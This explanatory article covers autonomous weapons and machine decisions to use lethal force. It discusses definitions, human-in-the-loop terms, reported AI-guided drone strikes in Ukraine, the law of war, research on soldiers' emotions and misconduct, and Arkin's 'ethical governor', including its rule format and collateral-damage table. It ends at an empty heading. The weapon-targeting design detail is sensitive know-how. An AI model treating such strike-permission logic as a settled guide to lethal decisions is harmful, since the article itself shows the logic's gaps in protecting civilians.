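# Emotional intelligence, ethical reasoning and policy constraints in machine decisions to use lethal force

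## What is a machine decision to use lethal force?

An autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after a person activates it. Older weapons such as land mines and the automatic guns that navies mount against incoming missiles fit this description. Armies are now widening the range of targets they set such weapons to attack, which raises the question of what would restrain the weapons. Emotion, a sense of right and wrong, the law, and orders all restrain a soldier who aims a rifle at someone. Engineers have tried to build counterparts of these restraints into weapons, but critics doubt that anyone can. Governments have discussed the matter in Geneva since 2014.

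The word "decision" is itself disputed. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, an investigation for the New York Times, quotes the colonel who commands air defence in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia as saying, "Machines are making decisions to strike." The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, rejects this description in its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which says that a human being always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The two descriptions are compatible. A person decides to activate the weapon, and its software then determines which object or person the force will hit, and when. "Machine decision" is a convenient name for that later step, and using it does not imply that a weapon understands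 or intends anything.

### From sensor to strike

An attack has four functions. Detecting means picking up a signal, such as heat, movement, shape, sound or a radar emission. Identifying means comparing that signal with a stored description, the target profile. Selecting means choosing one matching object to strike, and engaging means applying the force. Sari (2026) quotes a definition by the chair of the Geneva expert group on these weapons that names the last three: "identify, select, and engage". In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark explains that selecting and engaging are the "critical" functions because they bring about the violence most directly, whereas software can handle take-off, navigation and landing without raising serious ethical concern. The ICRC also uses these two functions to define autonomy,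 so it does not count a weapon as autonomous if it merely steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, performs all four functions. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles while it searches. After launch it surveys a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes. Nobody approves the dive, and the Harpy needs no radio link to an operator. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. None of this requires artificial intelligence, though AI widens the range of things a sensor can match.

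A remotely piloted drone leaves the critical functions with a person. Russia, for instance, flies large numbers of drones that a pilot steers through a trailing fibre-optic cable to a target the pilot has chosen. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who then makes the decision. Israel's Lavender is the best-known example. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises reporting by +972 Magazine and the Guardian that Lavender generates and ranks targets for human approval. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

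The definition determines which weapons a rule would cover. The Pentagon's definition is worded almost the same as the ICRC's, and the Harpy meets it. Enemark notes that the British government has used a much stricter definition, which requires an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon does that, so the defence ministry could say that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

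### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role in selecting and engaging targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected; the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" guided missiles. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop.

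The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are less precise than they sound. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given zone as out of the loop, even though its commander can switch it off, which might suggest a human on the loop. It classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence the same way, because no human can monitor and react at the speed of these machines. The entry classes a self-aiming rifle that fires only at a target a person has selected as on the loop, whereas the Pentagon would class it as in the loop. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) rightly warns that these are not universally agreed legal classifications.

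The same aircraft can also move between the categories without a hardware change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the firm's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Orders and operating procedure, which could be changed, keep the weapon from being autonomous.

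It is also not always clear when a person has "selected" a target. The Pentagon lets an operator select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation it sighted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is doubtful that the original human choice still applies to each strike.

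### What is in use, and how anyone would know

In October 2025 the ICRC said that armed forces generally used autonomous weapons other than mines against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present and almost always with an operator who could step in. It also said that the types of target and the situations of use were broadening. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development".

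Reports from Ukraine suggest that some weapons already attack without an operator's involvement. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, select and attack targets on its own. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones in a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

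The evidence is better for a strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Kramer, Russian operators programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and near the station the drone chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall instead and killed three civilians. Investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks in the city found Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas. The computers' contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian officials could view stored terrain images and code that, they said, showed which types of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

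Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its consumer products. This is limited evidence that the drone selected its own target, since the same module has turned up in several other Russian weapons, and a drone without an antenna may be flying to stored coordinates. The code is stronger evidence, but the account of it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Reports also differ on how much the operators chose. Kramer writes that they picked the petrol station, while Hindustan Times reports that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. If the station itself was the target, one could argue that a person selected it and the software chose only the aim point.

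Most strikes leave much less evidence. Both armies routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which an operator designates a target and software completes the final seconds of the attack after jamming has cut the radio link. Such a drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that finds its own target. Hindustan Times points out that the difference lies in the software and in whether a person made the final choice, and that proof of either is likely to come only from wreckage. Small Wars Journal adds that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation harder to verify and easier to deny.

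Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human makes the decision to use the technology. The figure counts strikes that used AI guidance but does not show who selected the targets. An older dispute remains unresolved for similar reasons. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

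### What people settle beforehand, and what the law asks of them

Before launching a weapon, however autonomous, people write or train its target profile, set where and for how long it may operate, and load any rules its software will apply. A narrow profile, such as the sonar signature and shape of one type of enemy submarine, leaves fewer things to mistake for a target than a broad one does. The user still cannot know which particular object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly where and when it will happen.

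International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, and four of its duties bear directly on these choices. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, judged by what the attacker could foresee. Precautions in attack require those in charge to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The fourth duty is not to attack anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, and a combatant can gain this protection within seconds.

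These duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. With an autonomous weapon, they have to do much of their judging before they activate it. In the ICRC's view, each strike is a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated, although lawyers disagree about where an attack starts and ends. The person who activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while active, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

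Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and how its forces may use force. They are often more restrictive than the law. For example, the law of war allows a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant who is not shooting back, but the orders for a particular patrol may forbid firing except in self-defence. No order, however, can make an unlawful attack lawful. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill on autonomous weapons, lists the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement as separate requirements for a weapon's use. The law changes slowly and uses general terms such as "excessive", whereas rules of engagement can be quite specific and can change with the mission, so software built around them would need frequent revision.

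### Three ways to encode a restraint

A developer can write a rule for when a weapon must hold fire. The programmer states a condition, such as that the weapon must not fire at anything bearing a red cross, and the software checks it before each strike. People can read and test such a rule, but its weakness is that it depends on what the sensors can measure. Enemark gives the example of sparing people of small stature in order to spare children, where a physical measurement stands in for the moral category that matters.

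Restraint can also come from training. Developers show a system thousands of images, and it learns patterns from them instead of following steps that a person wrote. This lets it handle situations that nobody foresaw, but it also means, as Kramer observes, that no one can fully predict what it might do.

The remaining method limits where and when the weapon operates, and requires no judgement by the machine. The Harpy cannot fly beyond a set time or outside set boundaries. Armed forces similarly fix weapons in place or put up barriers to keep civilians away. But these limits do not adjust to what happens within them. Enemark notes that the Harpy is apparently not designed to deactivate itself if people unexpectedly come close to the radar it is about to hit.

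A single weapon can combine these methods. According to Kramer, the Zaporizhzhia drone had a set destination and was trained to recognise certain objects. Those features directed its attack but did not protect the people beside the wall.

### Emotional intelligence, felt and functional

Law, orders and emotional intelligence all restrain soldiers. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise emotions in others and to use and regulate one's own when making decisions. A soldier at a checkpoint uses it when he sees that an approaching driver is panicking rather than attacking, and notices that his own anger after an ambush is pushing him to fire.

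In a machine, emotional intelligence can only mean processes that serve some of the same functions as the human kind, with no claim that the machine feels anything. Examples would be software that labels a person's posture as frightened, or a stored number that rises after a civilian death and tightens the conditions for firing again. Testing can address whether either would work well enough to rely on without settling whether machines could ever have feelings.

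People arguing about autonomous weapons often confuse the two senses. Enemark reports the argument that fear and anger drive many atrocities, so a machine that cannot feel them should commit fewer. He also reports the reply that soldiers sometimes spare an enemy the rules allow them to kill, out of compassion or mercy, and that no machine can do this. Both arguments infer how a machine will behave from its lack of feeling, and that inference is less reliable than it seems. A weapon that feels no fear will still shoot too soon if its designers let it fire on weak evidence of a threat.

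## What do emotions do in a human decision to kill or hold fire?

A soldier deciding whether to shoot usually has little time and poor information, and emotion can push him toward firing or holding fire. Anyone who wants to replace soldiers with machines that feel nothing needs to know roughly how often emotion leads soldiers to kill wrongly and how often it leads them to spare someone. The evidence is uneven because armies have surveyed their troops about misconduct, while accounts of mercy come mostly from memoirs.

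### Fear, anger and self-protection

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known case against emotion. He thinks robots could eventually behave better than soldiers in war and so kill fewer civilians, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

Arkin's argument starts from self-preservation. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed risks his life by waiting. A robot has no life to lose, so its commander can have it hold fire, move closer for a better look and, if necessary, be shot at before it fires. Arkin adds that designers can leave out the anger and frustration that build up in combat.

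Arkin also thinks a machine could avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe and overlook whatever contradicts it. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

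These are claims about what designers might achieve. Arkin calls his own work very preliminary and says that telling combatants from civilians is one of the unsolved problems. The argument that a robot can hold fire because it doesn't need to protect itself also depends on the robot's job. A robot scouting an empty building can wait, but one guarding a convoy fires to protect the soldiers in it and has no more time than they do. A commander with few robots may also not want to lose any.

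Emotion does not explain every atrocity. Arkin lists revenge after heavy losses and overpowering frustration among the likely causes of war crimes, but also unclear orders, poor training and pressure to produce a high body count. He also notes that some armed groups kill civilians because it serves their strategy. People can make that choice calmly, and a weapon without feelings would carry it out.

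Some of Arkin's evidence suggests that too little feeling can also be dangerous. He cites the historian Joanna Bourke and the former army officer Dave Grossman on how distance affects people who kill. At long enough range, a soldier can pretend that he is not killing human beings and so feel no regret. Arkin concludes that something must restrain the technology itself, but a weapon that feels nothing is not an obvious remedy for a lack of feeling.

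### What American troops in Iraq reported

For evidence about serving soldiers, Arkin relies on a US Army mental health survey in Iraq. Harben (2007) reports in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that a team of Army experts collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between late August and early October 2006, and also held focus groups. Earlier surveys in the series had asked about stress, morale and depression, and this one added questions about ethics at the request of the American command in Iraq.

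About 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated civilians, meaning they had damaged property or hit or kicked someone when it was not necessary. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. The answers to some other questions follow. The torture figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* and the rest from Arkin.

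| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had met ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

David Petraeus, the commander in Iraq, responded to the results with a letter reminding the troops that their values distinguished them from the enemy, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

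The survey is good evidence that mistreatment happened and that many soldiers would have covered for a comrade, but much weaker evidence of how common either was. *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007) reports that officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, so the percentages do not describe American troops in general. MHAT V, the Army's report on the following year's survey, acknowledges that the ethics questions used unvalidated scales with no norms. Each soldier also judged for himself whether kicking someone had been "necessary", and some of those who had done worse presumably did not report it.

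Published versions of the results also differ somewhat. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44 percent as the share of soldiers who would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, whereas Arkin's list implies 55 percent. In the paper's table, 13 percent of soldiers admitted to needless property damage alone, more than the 10 percent that the Army announced for damage and assault together. Neither account explains the differences.

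A more basic limitation for Arkin's purpose is that the survey did not ask troops whether they had unlawfully killed anyone. The questions about their own conduct covered insults, property damage, and hitting or kicking. Two more asked whether members of their unit had modified or ignored the rules of engagement, so several soldiers could have reported the same incident. Troops said only what they would do if a comrade had unlawfully killed someone, and MHAT V cites research showing that attitudes predict behaviour quite weakly. Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, made a similar point about the torture answers in 2007, calling such thoughts normal among people who had seen friends injured and insisting that the troops were not acting on them.

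### Does anger cause the misconduct?

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels. This fits Arkin's argument, but the angrier soldiers may also have seen more fighting, which could cause both the anger and the misconduct. Later studies tried to separate the effects of anger and fighting. In *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (2013), Wilk, Bliese and colleagues measured how strongly several factors were associated with unethical conduct. Aggression had the strongest association, with a coefficient of 0.30, followed by witnessing atrocities (0.14), fighting (0.13) and post-traumatic stress disorder (0.04).

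Warner and colleagues got a similar result for PTSD in a single brigade. Soldiers who screened positive for it had about four times the odds of mistreating civilians, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other factors. Only 28 soldiers in that analysis admitted mistreatment. Combat exposure may not fully explain mistreatment, however. According to MHAT V, soldiers surveyed in 2007 had seen considerably less fighting than those surveyed in 2006, yet they reported about as much mistreatment of civilians. On balance, the studies support Arkin's suspicion of anger, although none shows that removing the anger would have prevented the misconduct.

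Arkin goes further and says it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". Warner and colleagues have evidence against this. In the winter of 2007–08, commanders in Iraq gave a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers a 60-to-90-minute training session, in which officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and led a discussion. The researchers compared 397 soldiers who answered the Army's survey before the training with 421 who answered about three months after it. The share who admitted needless property damage fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant rose from 41.6 to 64.4 percent. The share who admitted hitting and kicking also fell, from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, but that drop could be due to chance.

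The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers whose officers had just told them what was expected may have been less willing to admit to misconduct. Even so, the result suggests that leadership explains much of how soldiers behave. Machines should therefore have to outperform well-led soldiers, which is a harder standard than outperforming the average soldier in the 2006 survey.

### Soldiers who held fire

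The opposite case begins with soldiers who had a lawful target in their sights and did not shoot. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such episodes from memoirs and letters in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and writers on the ethics of war now call them the "naked soldier" cases.

The poet Robert Graves was sniping from a British trench in the First World War when he saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. George Orwell was fighting in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot at fascists, and that a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". The Italian officer Emilio Lussu had a clear shot at a young Austrian officer in the opposing trench. The Austrian lit a cigarette, and Lussu found that he wanted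 one too. He could not fire, and the corporal beside him would not either.

None of these men had surrendered or been wounded, so the law of war did not protect them. Walzer accepts that killing them would have broken no rule, but he is interested in why soldiers find it so hard. The bath, the trousers and the cigarette drew attention to a person with a life of his own, and for a moment he no longer looked like a threat. In a passage reproduced in Open University teaching material, Walzer describes soldiers who see their enemies as "poor sods, just like me", trapped in a war they did not make. The same recognition supports binding rules, such as the ban on killing the wounded.

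It is hard to say how many lives this restraint saves overall. Graves handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the bather. An enemy who is spared may kill one of the soldier's comrades the next day. The episodes also come from gifted writers who thought them worth recording, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary soldiers do the same. But they do show that feeling can protect people where the law does not, since a weapon that followed the law perfectly and did nothing more would have fired at all three men.

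A famous statistic from the American army historian S.L.A. Marshall seems to show that such reluctance is widespread. Marshall claimed in 1947 that only about 15 percent of infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical Second World War engagement, though some 80 percent had the chance. Arkin repeats the figure as a sign of how poorly people perform in combat, while other writers take it as proof that most people are unwilling to kill.

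Historians have good reasons to doubt Marshall's figure for how many soldiers fired their weapons in combat. Marshall said he had interviewed infantry companies soon after they fought. In 1988 the military historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the statistics, and that an officer who had accompanied him did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later examined wartime questionnaires from Canadian infantry officers and found little evidence that soldiers were failing to fire; some officers complained that their men fired too much. Even an accurate figure would not show why soldiers held fire. They may do so out of pity, but also because they are terrified, cannot see anyone to shoot at or do not want to give away their position. It is therefore best for neither side of the argument to rely on Marshall's figure.

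### Is emotion part of moral reasoning?

In *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer at the University of the West of Scotland, argues that emotion is indispensable to moral reasoning, which is a broader claim than the memoirs can support. She concedes that emotion can lead to revenge killings and deliberate cruelty, but thinks it also produces the empathy and caution that people need to judge unclear situations, especially when legal standards depend on what is "reasonable". She thinks war ought to be difficult for those who wage it, and that the distress of killing restrains violence. She would allow military AI, but only to help people decide.

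Wilson supports this mainly by citing other scholars, and she doesn't estimate whether emotion prevents more wrongful killing than it causes. Some of her arguments have little to do with emotion, such as her point that opaque software may be no more predictable than a person. She also thinks respect for the dead requires a human who can answer for the decision, which would hold even if a machine made fewer mistakes. Psychologists have tested her central claim, that people reason badly about right and wrong without emotion.

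Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* summarises a classification by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who sorts the moral emotions into four classes rather than simply into helpful and harmful ones. Contempt, anger and disgust condemn other people. Shame, embarrassment and guilt are directed at oneself. Compassion responds to the suffering of others. Gratitude and elevation, the uplift of seeing someone behave well, respond to the goodness of others.

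Haidt classes anger as a moral emotion, but it is also the emotion most closely tied to misconduct in the Iraq studies. A soldier enraged by a friend's death may feel that beating a villager is justice, while another soldier may step in out of anger at the comrade doing the beating. In Warner and colleagues' first sample, 5 percent of soldiers said they had stopped a member of their unit from mistreating a civilian. A designer who removed everything resembling anger from a machine would also remove this motive to intervene. Fear for oneself is easier to leave out because it is not on Haidt's list of moral emotions.

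The strongest evidence that reasoning needs emotion comes from people with brain damage. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who had lost tissue in the lower middle part of his frontal lobes after an operation for a tumour. Elliot still scored well on tests of intelligence and memory. He could reason sensibly about moral and social problems on paper, but he made one ruinous choice after another in his own life. He also felt very little, even when looking at disturbing pictures.

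Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. With experience, people's bodies come to react to options that have turned out badly before, perhaps with a tightening of the stomach. The reaction steers them away from those options before they have finished thinking, and leaves fewer to consider. Without it, a person can list the consequences of each choice indefinitely and still choose badly.

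He and his colleagues tested the idea with a card game in which players drew from four decks. Two decks paid large prizes but lost players money in the long run, while the other two paid smaller prizes but left them ahead. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks. They also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. Patients with damage like Elliot's didn't sweat in anticipation and kept drawing from the bad decks.

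The main criticism is that the healthy players may have worked the game out. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated it with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. If they already knew, the sweating might accompany the decision without guiding it. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks normally start with a run of wins, so players have to abandon a good first impression. When they reordered the cards so that the losses showed up early, patients with frontal damage did about as well as healthy players. The patients may have trouble changing their minds, which was also the problem aboard the Vincennes.

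In a 2007 experiment by Michael Koenigs and colleagues, six patients with this kind of frontal damage read dilemmas in which they could save several people by directly harming one, for instance by smothering a baby whose crying would lead enemy soldiers to a hiding place. They approved of the harm more often than other people did. This partly supports Wilson, since it suggests that people are usually reluctant to kill in part because of what they feel. However, the cases were imaginary, and philosophers disagree about whether the patients' answers were wrong.

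### Which functions would a weapon need?

Damasio's patients show how a human brain fails when it loses something it normally relies on. Software that never had emotions might reach good decisions in another way, much as chess programs play well without fear of losing. A designer needs to know what emotion does for a soldier, and whether something else could do it.

Fear for one's own life, the wish for revenge and the loyalty that makes soldiers cover for one another seem safe to leave out of a weapon. Fear helps direct attention to danger, but a weapon can search for threats without valuing its own survival. Loyalty matters because many troops in Iraq would not have reported a comrade for a violation. Arkin suggests that robots serving alongside soldiers could record and report violations, which requires a camera and an honest chain of command rather than emotions.

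Compassion would be harder to replace. It led Orwell to notice a detail that no target profile would have included, and to give it enough weight to hold fire. A weapon would need to recognise that a person has become helpless and let that override a match with its target profile. The law already requires this for people who are surrendering or wounded, but not for a man in his bath. Someone would therefore have to decide whether the weapon should spare people the law allows it to kill, and an army might well refuse.

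Guilt makes people more careful after they have caused harm, and the dread of it may make them careful beforehand. A weapon would need an equivalent way to become more restrictive when an attack goes wrong, and engineers have tried to build one in the form of artificial guilt. It would also need to give up its first interpretation when new data contradict it, which the crew of the Vincennes did not do. Leaving out emotion does not guarantee this, since software can also fail to correct an early mistake.

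Leaving emotion out of a machine's decisions may be harder than it sounds. If engineers train a weapon on records of soldiers in combat, those records will include shots fired out of fear or anger. Unless someone finds and removes those examples, the software may learn to fire in the same circumstances.

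## How can the law of war and rules of engagement be written into a weapon?

The best-known attempt is the ethical governor, software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It checks each proposed attack against coded versions of the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any that fail. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan designed it with funding from the US Army Research Office and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

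The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin's group made theirs a separate component so that it could be added to a robot whose other software contains no legal rules. This also keeps the coded rules in one place, where people can read them.

### From a proposed attack to a decision to fire

Before the governor evaluates any target, the robot must have authority to use lethal force, there must be a military need for that force, and a person must have accepted responsibility. The governor then follows five steps.

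1. **Evidence.** Software turns sensor data, maps and orders into short statements, such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility". A kill zone is an area in which the orders allow attacks. The statements go on a shared list called the blackboard, which the software rebuilds each time the robot proposes to fire.
2. **Identification.** The robot's perception system labels the target as, say, a combatant and gives a number for how certain it is. If the number falls below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better look.
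3. **Prohibitions.** The governor tests every active rule that forbids an attack. A single match blocks the attack.
4. **Obligations.** The governor then looks for a rule that requires an attack. At least one must apply.
5. **Expected harm.** A search through the available weapons and release positions looks for an attack whose expected harm is acceptable. If it finds none, the robot holds fire.

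As a formula, the robot may fire only if

D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". D is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is the condition of a prohibition, each O is the condition of an obligation, and P is true if the search has found an acceptable attack. In the 2009 version, the test for P sat inside the search routine. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, wrote it into the main algorithm in 2012.

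The obligation step makes the governor stricter than the law of war, which generally permits a soldier to attack an enemy combatant without requiring it. The robot holds fire unless its orders demand an attack. If they do and the other tests pass, the governor has no step for sparing the target for some other reason. It would have let a robot with orders to engage enemy infantry shoot the man Orwell saw holding up his trousers.

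The prohibitions also depend on the information the robot has. A rule against attacking near a hospital takes effect only if the blackboard contains a statement that a hospital is nearby. If the map omits the hospital and the sensors miss it, the rule does not block the attack.

When the governor blocks an attack, the robot normally carries on with its mission, and the governor reports the rule responsible to the planning software and the human commander. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the algorithm has the robot treat that person as a noncombatant and notify friendly forces to take them prisoner. This too works only if the perception system recognises the surrender or the wound.

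### A rule in code

Each rule is a small record, which Arkin's group calls a constraint. The one below protects cultural property.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings devoted to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
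| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" here means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. When both statements in the logical form are true, the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. The two descriptions let an operator see why the robot held fire, but do not affect the decision.

The programmer has changed the law in two ways while translating it. The full description bars attacks on cultural property, while the logical form bars attacks on anything near it, so someone has to decide what counts as near. The law also withdraws the protection in some circumstances, such as when enemy forces use a protected building for military purposes, but the logical form has no such exception. Both changes make the code protect more than the law does, but a programmer could just as easily simplify a rule so that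 it protects less.

The prototype uses propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Arkin and colleagues argue that fairly simple logic is enough because the law and the rules of engagement are relatively clear about what they require and forbid. A mission boundary or a list of hospitals is clear in this way, but a ban on "excessive" harm is much less so.

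The governor stores rules from the law of war in long-term memory. These apply to every mission, and the design requires two people to approve any change to them. Rules of engagement go into short-term memory and last for one mission. Each constraint also has a switch that turns it on or off, so a commander can change the rules of engagement without a programmer rewriting the software. The switch can also record an operator's decision to override a rule.

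### How the software limits civilian harm

The search in the last step begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For every position from which that weapon would succeed, the software checks the prohibitions again, because a bomb dropped on one side of a convoy may damage a hospital that would be unharmed if the bomb fell on the other side. It then estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, friendly troops and enemy troops, and keeps the position with the lowest total.

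Whether that total is acceptable depends on the target's military necessity, a score from 1 to 5 for how important it is to destroy. The prototype used this table:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
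| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The designers chose these hypothetical values only to run their examples. Levels 3 and 4 have identical limits, and level 5 has no limit.

If the harm is too great, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot holds fire. The search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position, so it finds the least harmful way to use that weapon but does not check whether a weaker one would harm fewer people.

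The table also leaves the hardest part of proportionality to people, who must decide how much civilian harm each level of necessity justifies and give the target its score. The software then looks up the answer. In a survey of the field, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could determine on its own whether an attack is proportionate.

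### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's group published two simulations in 2009. In both, an unmanned aircraft patrols a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The targets have a military necessity value of 2. The designers set the aircraft's ordinary software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that there would be attacks for the governor to block.

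In one simulation, which Arkin and colleagues say they modelled loosely on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The blackboard records that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, lies within a kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. Being near the landmark triggers the rule on cultural property, and the governor blocks the attack.

The soldiers survive because the designers classed a cemetery as a cultural landmark; no rule in the simulation covers mourning. The landmark rule would not have protected them if they had held the funeral in an open field inside the kill zone. Nor would the law, since combatants do not gain immunity by attending a funeral. To spare mourners, a commander would need to add a rule of engagement, and the aircraft would need some way to recognise a funeral.

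In the other simulation, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and a rule of engagement requires the aircraft to attack enemy convoys, so the governor moves on to the search.

The most effective weapon is the GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb. The software rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because the law protects it, or the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It eventually finds a position from which the bomb would damage neither. The people in the taxi may die, but the table allows low collateral damage at level 2, so the governor permits the attack.

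In the prototype's invented weapon data, the bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The aircraft also carries Hellfire missiles, which have a 20 percent chance and a radius of 20 feet. A missile might well have spared the taxi, but the software checked the bomb first and stopped searching when it passed. Attackers have a legal duty of precaution to choose means that spare civilians where feasible, so a military lawyer might want to know why the search ended there.

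In the same data, the bomb's radius for damage to buildings is only 500 feet. A building can therefore be outside that radius but inside the much larger one in which people may be hurt, so a rule that protects a hospital from structural damage doesn't necessarily protect a patient walking outside it.

### What the simulations assumed

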